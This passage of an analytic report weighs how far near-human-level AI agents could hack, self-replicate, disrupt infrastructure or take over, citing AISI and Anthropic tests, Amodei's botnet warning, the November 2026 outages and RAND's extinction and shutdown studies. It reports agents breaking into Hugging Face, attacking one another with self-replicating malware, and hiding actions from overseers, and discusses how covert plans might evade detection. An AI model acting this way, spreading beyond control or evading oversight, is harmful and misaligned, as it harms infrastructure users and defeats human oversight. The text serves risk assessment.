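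The limits on prediction matter much more for a takeover, since the system would have to keep power as well as seize it. They most weaken scenarios in which a system secretly arranges events years in advance. Commenters under the forum version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* reply that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. That is a good reply, because a system could collect money and access and wait for an opportunity without knowing when one would come. Human plotters do the same, and their plans are simple enough for other people to understand and sometimes stop.

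Relying on feedback also makes a secret plan easier to discover, because the system has to keep checking progress and intervening when things go wrong, and each intervention may be noticed. If a two-year plan needs one intervention a week, and each has a 3 per cent chance of exposing the plan, the chance that the plan stays secret through all 104 is about 4 per cent. The system could lower this risk by intervening less often, but its errors would then have longer to grow.

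The calculation treats the interventions as independent. This overstates the chance that the people watching will notice one, because a system that has found a method they miss can use it again. The calculation also assumes that people act on what they notice, but OpenAI's staff let a misbehaving run continue after the alert in June.

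## How far AI agents could disrupt digital infrastructure

A near-human-level AI system would probably do its first serious damage to digital infrastructure, because computers give an agent quick, clear feedback, which the weather and politics don't. Digital infrastructure means the networks, cloud services, software supply chains and control systems that other services run on. In a large attack, the attacker usually gains access to a computer, keeps that access, spreads to other machines, and then disrupts services that people rely on. There is good evidence that AI agents can gain access, but much less that they can cause this kind of disruption.

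### Three outages without AI

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He apparently meant no harm, but the program kept copying itself onto machines it had already infected until they were too slow to use. In the 2017 NotPetya attack, Russian military hackers hid malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it destroyed data at companies around the world. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update. The outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, small businesses and government offices, according to Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*.

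| Event | Machines affected | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000, perhaps a tenth of the internet | $100,000 to $10 million |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No reliable total; about 49,000 at the shipping company Maersk alone | Over $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | About 8.5 million | Over $5 billion at the largest American companies |

These rough figures suggest that the number of machines affected is a poor guide to the damage. NotPetya probably hit far fewer computers than the CrowdStrike update but may well have cost more, because it destroyed data. Most of the computers that the CrowdStrike update crashed worked again once someone had removed a bad file. Two of the three events were mistakes. In all three, the failures spread quickly because many machines ran the same software, and people restored most services within days or weeks.

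### Getting in

Tests of whether agents can gain access usually require a model to find a weakness in a computer and use it to retrieve hidden data. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level tasks of this kind in the spring of 2026. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates a model's time horizon on security tasks, meaning how long a task can take a human expert before the model's success rate falls below 80%. METR's similar measure uses 50%. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models succeeded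 at nearly all of them, so the tests were too easy to measure the models' limits.

Real attacks have been less impressive. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic believed that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, leaving people to choose the targets and decide when to take data. But Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that the attackers got into only a minority of the targets, that the model invented findings and login details, and that some experts thought Anthropic had overstated how independently the model worked.

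Sceptics also point out that GPT-5.5, which performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks, was launched publicly without leading to a catastrophe, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes. This is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts of what people would do with such a model, but weaker evidence about agents running without a product's safeguards, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face.

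A low success rate matters less to an attacker that doesn't care whom it hits. Suppose one organisation in 20 has a weakness that an agent can find. An agent that tries 30 organisations will get into one or two on average, and a thousand agents that each try a different 30 will get into about 1,500. Running more agents helps much less against a particular target, such as one country's payment system, if that target is among the 19 in 20 without a weakness that an agent can find.

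### Moving through a network

AISI's most realistic published test, *The Last Ones*, starts with the attacker already inside a simulated company network. The model has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking over all of it, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

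A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to say how much better the later version was. Performance also kept improving as AISI allowed the models more computation, up to the highest limit it set.

The simulation is easier than most real attacks because the network has no security staff and no software to detect or block an intruder, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The network is also small, and AISI's experts built it with a route through it, whereas a real company may have old and unfamiliar systems that lead nowhere. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI still described its simulated networks as lacking active defenders.

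Defenders could make a large difference over so many steps. If a model finishes 60 per cent of the time without opposition, and defenders have a 5 per cent chance of detecting and removing it at each of the 32 steps, its chance of finishing falls to about 12 per cent. This assumes that the steps are independent and that defenders are monitoring their systems throughout. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during faulty tests told the company that they hadn't previously detected the break-ins, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Hugging Face did detect its intruders.

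Keeping access is therefore fairly easy in a neglected system and hard in one that somebody watches.

AISI's other simulation, *Cooling Tower*, is of an attack on industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places such as factories and power stations. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the attack as having seven steps. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary computers, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the control system. The later version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

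That result makes it hard to argue that agents can't move from office computers to industrial ones. But it comes from one undefended simulation, with no physical equipment at risk. A real plant usually has staff who can operate equipment by hand, as well as safety devices that work without the network. Both sets of results probably understate what the best agents can now do, because developers have released more capable models since the spring.

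### Copying itself from machine to machine

A self-replicating system can set up a working copy of itself, which can then do the same. In AISI's simplified tests of this ability, success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, found similar success among eight leading models, which completed 26 of 40 combinations of model and task. However, a model can score in *SOCK* by copying a file on the computer it is already using. To spread across the internet, it would also have to get into someone else's computer, find enough computing power there, and avoid removal.

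A large model can't run on most of the machines an attacker could easily take over, so Anthropic experimented with small ones and published the results on 12 October. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could already do many of the separate tasks involved in self-replication, but couldn't reliably do them all in sequence. If small models keep improving as they have, Anthropic expects them to be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026.

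In one experiment, Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion weights on 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. In another, one model coordinated the spread of a second across a virtual network and reached all eight available machines in four of five trials, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură*. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the full replication test. Anthropic had simplified that test and removed some of the security.

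Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist who worries that an AI system spread over many devices would be difficult to contain because it wouldn't rely on any central service. It also quotes Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He found the paper it reports on interesting, but with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".

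Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied self-copying programs since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear. But in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he says the weakness the model had to exploit in the test network was trivial. He also thinks "self-replicating" is partly the wrong word, because a traditional worm puts a complete copy of itself on every machine, while Anthropic divided one model among several machines.

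That division would slow an AI worm down. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under an attacker's control. One called Kimwolf, which Cybernews reported on in 2025, included more than 1.8 million Android devices. If every 15 devices ran one copy of a small model, a botnet that size would hold about 120,000 copies. Reaching that number from a single copy would take 17 doublings. The Korea Times reports that parts of the process could take days on such weak hardware. If each doubling took three days, the spread would take about seven weeks, whereas the Morris worm needed only hours.

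Even this slow growth isn't guaranteed. Each copy would have to capture more than 15 new devices, on average, before it lost the ones it was running on, which could happen when people unplugged devices such as televisions. If each of the 15 devices had a 2 per cent chance of dropping out on any day, there would be only about a 40 per cent chance that all of them kept running for three days. A more reliable system would need spare devices for every copy, so it would have to capture even more.

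An agent could also spread without copying its model. *Personality self-replicators*, a forum post, notes that some agents consist of a few text files and an ordinary program, which sends every question to a model running elsewhere. Those files are tiny and easy to copy. The agent stops working if the company running the model cuts it off, though it could switch to another company. According to the post, such agents are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but would probably be about as hard to get rid of as computer viruses.

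There is some evidence that agents might spread without orders. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared piece of software, each in a different programming language, so that none could succeed without undoing the others' work. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the copies attacked one another with self-replicating programs. This was an experiment, but the company designed it to resemble behaviour it had already seen in real use. The result suggests that a swarm could do damage even while its members were working against each other.

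### Disrupting services

An attacker can cause widespread disruption without controlling many machines if it can reach the few that others depend on. In 2016 criminals used Mirai, a botnet made of routers, cameras and other household devices, to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic. They also hit Dyn, a company that helped computers find websites by name. Amazon, GitHub, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter went offline for many users in the United States and parts of Europe, although nobody had broken into any of them.

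Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, thinks swarms of agents could already do billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) also quotes Jack Nelson of Ivanti, another security company, who argues that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause real disruption. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, but NotPetya did spread in much the way Madduluri describes.

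Electricity and other physical services are harder to disrupt for long. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is sceptical of an internet takeover. But he accepts in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that an agent could in theory black out a region's internet by getting into a power station, or by using an authorised person's login to order a shutdown. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi worries more about an industrial disaster caused by an out-of-control AI. He suggests that a system told to test security might do so by breaking it.

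None of the agents in the documented incidents of 2026 caused an outage on the scale of Mirai's, but they weren't trying to. An agent looking for the answers to a test gains nothing by breaking a server. Agents might more easily cause an outage by accident, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they overloaded one of the company's own systems. The harm would depend on whose system failed.

### Amodei's botnet

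On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that he had in mind a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet "with a persistent botnet" in 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027. He thought it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* gives the full sentence, in which he calls this "my worry". He was describing what might become possible and gave no probability.

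Several things would have to go wrong together. Agents' abilities would have to keep improving at their recent pace. A developer would have to run many of these agents with a faulty goal and weak controls, as OpenAI did, and fail to stop them in time. The agents would then need computing power that their owner couldn't switch off. They would also have to break into an enormous variety of devices and retake machines as fast as people cleaned or disconnected them.

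The computing power is probably the hardest of these to get. Traditional botnets cost little to run because a hijacked camera needs only a simple program to send junk traffic. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an AI swarm also needs models and chips, and he calls this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The seller of a commercial model can watch the swarm and cut it off, while a swarm that uses an open model needs someone to supply the chips.

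Anthropic's October experiments were partly an answer to that objection, since no seller could cut off a swarm running on TV boxes. But the small models that fit on such devices are much less capable than the ones that broke into Hugging Face. An AI botnet could instead run a few capable copies on good hardware and have them direct simple programs on the other machines. Bailey expects something like this, with most infected machines holding only a small tool that takes instructions. This would be faster and take fewer resources than putting a model on every machine, but defenders could again look for the copies giving instructions and switch them off.

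The internet's variety is another obstacle. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that it consists of many separate networks, joined by millions of routers with different manufacturers and operating systems. "There is no central switch to flip", he says, and the designers built the internet to survive the loss of any part of it. A capable agent could weaken this defence. Mirai's makers had to adapt their program by hand for each new kind of device, and Bailey thinks AI might automate that work, though he doesn't think Anthropic has convincingly shown that it can. Still, a method that works on one brand of camera does not give an agent control of a telephone company's main routers.

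"Taking over" the internet also has no agreed meaning. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that the more useful question is what the phrase means in practice. The prediction is very unlikely to come true by September 2027 if it means control of every network, but it could well come true if it means a botnet of several million devices that keeps coming back, which criminals nearly managed without AI.

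Losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars would be harder to cause. Two hundred billion dollars would be about 20 times the damage NotPetya did. Hijacked televisions alone are unlikely to cost that much, since their owners may not even notice. The agents would have to destroy data at many large organisations at once, or stop payments, transport and cloud services for weeks while people tried to restore them. An attacker with that aim might achieve it, but agents trying to pass a test or run more copies of themselves would gain more by keeping the networks working.

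Specialists disagree, though few defend the claim as Amodei worded it. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, calls the malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complains that nobody has explained how it would happen. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, told Gulf News that the attack on Hugging Face was a case of negligence, not of a supremely capable AI going rogue. By contrast, Chris Canal, whose company tests AI models, thinks Anthropic may be only slightly early about self-replication. He would have started to worry seriously in the summer of 2027. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says the likelihood isn't zero, but that nobody yet knows what it is.

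Anthropic may gain from attention to its warnings, and it filed to go public soon after its October post. Canal doubts that marketing was the motive and thinks AI companies fear one another's recklessness. The objections about chips and variety don't depend on anyone's motives. They make a takeover of the internet within a year improbable, but they apply much less to an attack the size of NotPetya, which didn't need much computing power and hit companies that happened to run the same software.

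### The outages of November 2026

Two months after Amodei's essay, many people thought his prediction was coming true. On 12 November a failure at Microsoft began to disrupt email and other workplace services around the world. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped all departures in the country. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines also had failures at about the same time.

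US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin encouraged the rumour on 16 November by telling Fox News that an unnamed expert thought "super intelligence" might be overwhelming older systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* reports that he also said he was 98 per cent certain the failures weren't cyberattacks, and that he offered no technical evidence about AI. Some people in the United States and Britain began panic-buying generators.

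Investigators found more ordinary causes. At a remote FAA site in Arkansas, technicians from the contractor L3Harris were replacing old copper lines with optical fibre when a new router began flooding the air traffic network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. NDTV Profit's *One Router, Over 9,000 Canceled Flights* reports that this affected 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres. The stop lasted from 3.54pm to 8.15pm Eastern time, and airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over the following days.

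Microsoft's failure had several causes that made one another worse. In July, its engineers introduced a software defect without noticing. In November, a routine transfer of traffic put extra load on the affected servers when about 14 per cent of them were already out of use. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the remaining servers and overloaded them, until more than 80 per cent had failed. Service took over 24 hours to recover fully. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

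The head of the FAA said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", and Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with AI agents or cyber activity. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* notes that both findings are preliminary. By 17 November, investigators hadn't explained exactly why one router caused so much traffic. Both organisations were also reporting on their own failures, but they named specific faults that others can check, while the AI theory rests on one anonymous expert.

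The outages show that a small fault can cause a severe disruption. A single router stopped a country's flights because old equipment couldn't cope with the traffic, and no intelligence was involved. An agent that made a bad change to a similar system might do as much damage without intending to. The same event shows that a severe disruption needn't kill anyone. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures, and IBTimes UK's *What Caused the US FAA Ground Stop* reports that all of them landed safely. Controllers protected passengers by halting departures, but a hospital can't always suspend its services to keep patients safe.

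### Finding flaws and repairing them

The models that help attackers find flaws in a system can also help its owner find them first. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to search a test version of its research platform for mistakes. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

However, a repair protects nobody until people install it. Anthropic pointed out in June 2026 that much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but repaired on only some devices. Attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw. Suppose people install the repair on half of the remaining machines each week. If attackers need four weeks to work out how to use the flaw, only about 6 per cent of the machines are still open to them. If AI cuts that to one day, about 91 per cent are, even though people install the repair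 just as quickly.

Defenders can respond by repairing flaws faster, and AI can help write the repairs, but someone still has to check that each repair doesn't break anything else. An update from CrowdStrike, a security company, disabled millions of its customers' computers. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says that AI models are now finding flaws faster than technology companies can safely fix them, and that this makes accidental failures more likely. AI could plausibly cause outages indirectly in this way, but this doesn't seem to explain the two largest failures in November, since the FAA's began with a change of cables and Microsoft's with a defect that had gone unnoticed since July.

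Keeping the best models away from attackers gives defenders some time, though perhaps not much. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at security tasks, and the gap was smaller in a later comparison covering progress up to February 2026. Anthropic has seen criminals move to open models after Claude's safeguards hindered them. A defender with early access to a strong model therefore has perhaps half a year to find and fix what vulnerabilities it can before attackers get a comparable one, and this period starts again with each new model.

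Large cloud companies should do fairly well in these conditions. They own their software, can test a repair on a few machines before installing it on the rest, and can afford the best models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to gain more from AI than attackers will. Their view is most convincing for companies like these, and least convincing for cheap cameras and TV boxes that no one updates and for hospitals or water companies that can't easily switch off old equipment to repair it.

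Much of what would protect those places is long-established and routine. Bailey recommends repairing devices, keeping important ones apart from the rest, and using good passwords. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on household devices. During the Mirai attacks, internet providers told customers that their devices were infected and restricted them to a short list of safe websites, which worked well. Anthropic suggests doing the same against AI worms. Defenders do not need to be cleverer than the agent to use these measures, but somebody has to pay for them, and the owner of a hijacked television has little reason to do so because leaving it infected does the owner very little harm.

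## What such a system would still need people for

An AI system that had spread through data centres, power stations and even hijacked televisions would still need people to deliver fuel, replace broken parts and make new chips. It would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, and they could stop it by withholding that work. How much this protects people depends on how long the machines could run without maintenance or new supplies, and on whether people would do the work without knowing what it was for.

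### Keeping the machines running

Cooling would fail first. A rack of 72 Rubin chips can give off more heat than 100 two-kilowatt heaters, so if the pumps stop, the chips have to shut down within minutes. Electricity might last longer. Coal and gas power stations need a steady supply of fuel, while nuclear and hydroelectric stations might run unattended for weeks or months, and solar panels for years. The grid that connects them is more fragile, because operators have to keep supply and demand balanced at every moment. There are few careful estimates of how long the power would stay on without people, and informal ones range from days to months.

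Chips wear out more slowly. If one in ten failed each year and nobody replaced them, a little under half would still work after seven years. But a server that needs all eight of its chips would have only about a 43 per cent chance of getting through the first year, so someone would have to open the machines and combine the working parts.

Making new chips is the hardest job, but a system could also put it off the longest. It could run on existing chips for years if it could keep a few of them powered and repaired. At the earlier estimate of 1 to 8 kilowatts per agent, a solar farm averaging ten megawatts, with batteries for the night, could run between 1,250 and 10,000 agents. That would be enough to keep a system in existence, though it would still need people to make the repairs.

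### When machines could look after themselves

Ajeya Cotra has proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone that would be easier to recognise than AGI. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks it plausible that within 5 to 10 years, between 2031 and 2036, a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she explains that the systems would need factories, mines and chip plants, and robots to run them. If a plague killed everyone, such systems could repair whatever broke and keep the power stations going. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates her there, thinks AI may never become self-sufficient.

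Ajeya Cotra expects AI to beat the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, according to a summary of an interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*. She expects such systems to need human help at first. They could use human labour to build robots for themselves, and within another one or two years the robots could be making chips, doing repairs and gathering raw materials.

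One or two years seems very short for work that includes opening mines and building chip factories. Even on Cotra's dates, near-human-level systems would need people for several years, because her sequence starts with systems better than the best experts. People would also do much of the building, so they would have time to reconsider. They might carry on anyway, because robots that can run a factory are worth a lot of money. If they did, ordinary business decisions would remove this protection without any AI system seizing anything.

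A takeover might need less than Cotra's milestone, which requires a population that can keep growing. Some people think one data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people would be enough to start with, though no such robots exist yet.

### Whether dependence protects people

AI Impacts argues that such a system would still need people. If it killed everyone, it would lose the people who run the power grid and make its chips, and it couldn't keep running without them. Reading every manual wouldn't solve this, because much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads and is passed on through apprenticeship. Other organisations have struggled to copy it even while the original engineers were alive. The system might work everything out for itself, but it couldn't be confident of that without trying. If it killed everyone before testing its own supply chain,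 its survival would depend on skills it had never used.

A system that plans ahead and cares whether it continues to exist would have a good reason not to kill the people it depends on. But it could still take power and leave them alive to work. Human rulers also depend on their subjects, and that has seldom stopped them from taking power.

The argument also fails for a system that isn't planning for its own survival. An agent that has to finish a task by this evening loses nothing if the power goes off next month. OpenAI's agents behaved a little like this when they overloaded an internal system they were using until it stopped working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that a badly specified objective or a company's unsafe decision can produce catastrophic behaviour without any hostility.

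But they also insist that evidence of severe disruption isn't evidence of extinction. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people would fail to intervene, and then fail to adapt or recover. That is harder to explain if the agent is careless, because if it brings down the grid it runs on, it stops, and the survivors can start repairing the damage. So its dependence may do little to prevent such a disaster, but should limit how long the agent can make it worse.

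### People as hands

Holden Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AI systems trying to overthrow humanity could get people to help them by paying, deceiving or threatening them, or by promising to treat them well after the takeover. These helpers could rent servers and buy land in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to see anything wrong. He therefore finds it not very reassuring that people could unplug the servers, though he agrees that this would make a takeover harder.

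Karnofsky calls such a place an "AI headquarters". It could grow by making money, buying more computers and building factories. It might eventually have enough weapons and human allies to make governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. Alternatively, the systems might stay on their owner's servers and make it look as though they were still working for the company. In his scenario they behave well most of the time, and their numbers grow because they are useful, until they see a chance to act together.

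The weakest part of this argument is Karnofsky's suggestion that a huge population of AI systems could run in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. A million of today's agents would need at least the output of a large nuclear reactor, and nobody can hide that much demand from an electricity company. A few thousand agents could fit in an ordinary warehouse, but that is far too few to outnumber people. More efficient models would change this over time.

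He is more convincing about the helpers. A builder who puts up a warehouse doesn't normally ask about the tenant's final goals, and an electrician who wires it has no reason to suspect anything. Most of the work would be like this, and people do it every day for clients they have never met. Unusual jobs, such as guarding the site against the police or making weapons, would be harder to fill because workers would want to know whom they were working for. Some would refuse, and others might report it. In the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent used several false identities to press a volunteer for a much smaller favour, accepting its code, and he refused.

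An agent with almost any goal might hire people, but only an agent with a lasting goal would have reason to buy land and then wait for years. The agents of 2026 have shown little sign of having such goals.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to test whether AI could kill everyone. They published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025, and Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't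 count the collapse of society as extinction.

Vermeer's team looked at three routes to human extinction, beginning with nuclear war. Nine countries have a combined total of just over 12,000 nuclear warheads. The team concluded that even if AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

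The team took engineered disease more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the researchers' view that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". They couldn't tell whether extinction by this route was likely, but they couldn't rule it out.

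The third route was deliberately changing the climate. People could survive ordinary warming by moving towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they couldn't say how AI would bring it about. Producing that much gas would take many workers, and the industry would have to escape international monitoring for as long as it operated.

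In all three cases, they found that an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing. A near-human-level system in 2026 lacks at least the last, and a poorly specified goal is very unlikely to produce the first. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, although someone might unintentionally build an AI with all four capabilities.

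Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for AI, though not impossible. This may understate the risk, because the team examined three kinds of threat separately and a capable adversary could combine them. The Sociable reports that the researchers acknowledged this, noting that a less deadly disease could still cause extinction if nuclear attacks then hit the places where survivors gathered. They also warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

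The study is even less reassuring about harm short of extinction. Vermeer calls nuclear war started by AI "cataclysmic", and a disease that left 800,000 people alive would still have killed about eight billion. AI could cause some of these outcomes without controlling anything physical. In one nuclear scenario, it feeds false messages or technical data to the people who decide whether to launch, and they order the launch.

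### What a shutdown would cost

If a system did spread around the world, people might have to damage their own infrastructure to stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and with worldwide effect.

The most violent way to fight such an AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how well this would work, since ordinary buildings weaken the pulse and data centres may be better shielded than most. It would probably badly damage electricity grids, which people would need to keep fighting the AI.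 Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard, partly because many of the companies that run its main networks are outside the United States. The US government might be able to stop the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations at the top of it are American. But local copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the networks would mean sending thousands of people to hundreds of sites, and Vermeer thinks that even then traffic would slow rather than stop.

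He lists what depends on the internet, though he doesn't put the cost in dollars: the control of industrial plants, finance, public safety, traffic and military operations. The November flight stoppage gives some idea of the scale, since that fault affected only one network, used by one industry in one country. A shutdown would also only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

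The third option is to release other AI programs that use up the computing power the rogue system needs, or that find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other two, and the defenders' programs could have whole data centres to themselves while the rogue system had to find machines wherever it could. But nobody has built such programs, and one with enough freedom to defeat the rogue system might itself be hard to control. He concludes that none of the three options is reliable, so governments should plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent the situation from arising.

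His pessimism, however, is about a rogue AI that is spreading around the world and can function without human maintainers, which goes well beyond a near-human-level system. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, and suggests that authorities might prefer them where they can identify the target. Those measures are the relevant ones for a system that runs in a few dozen known buildings. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so leaving all of it idle for a day would waste about $110 million. Its customers would also lose money, and some of them might be hospitals. The total cost would still probably be much less than that of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage.

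Knowing which building to switch off may be harder than paying for the shutdown. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the American president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. Real events support that finding. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, and in November a member of the American cabinet encouraged the rumour that superintelligence had caused the outages. Similar mistakes by officials could delay a local shutdown until it was too late, or needlessly cut off services that people need.

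### Which harms need physical reach

An AI system can cause a contained incident or a costly disruption without acting directly on the physical world. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted only on computers, as did the NotPetya malware.

It is less clear whether such a system would need people to cause mass deaths. An attack on computers could kill people if it shut down hospitals, water or electricity for long enough, and the number of deaths would depend mainly on how quickly repair crews could restore service. Otherwise the system would need access to something dangerous, or would have to help or deceive a person who had it. A person who had such access could do the physical work, and the AI might only need to give advice or tell a convincing lie.

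A takeover requires a lasting ability to act in the physical world. The second International AI Safety Report concluded that the systems of early 2026 couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the abilities that would have to improve a great deal first: long-term planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Since the Safety Report came out, agents have shown some skill at hiding what they do and getting into other people's computers. They have shown much less skill at planning over months, and none at running a power station without its staff.

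Until robots can run power stations, ports and chip factories, an AI system that took power would need millions of people to keep working in them, including many who knew they were working for it. Dictators have kept people working with the help of police and soldiers, and the system would have to recruit police and soldiers too.
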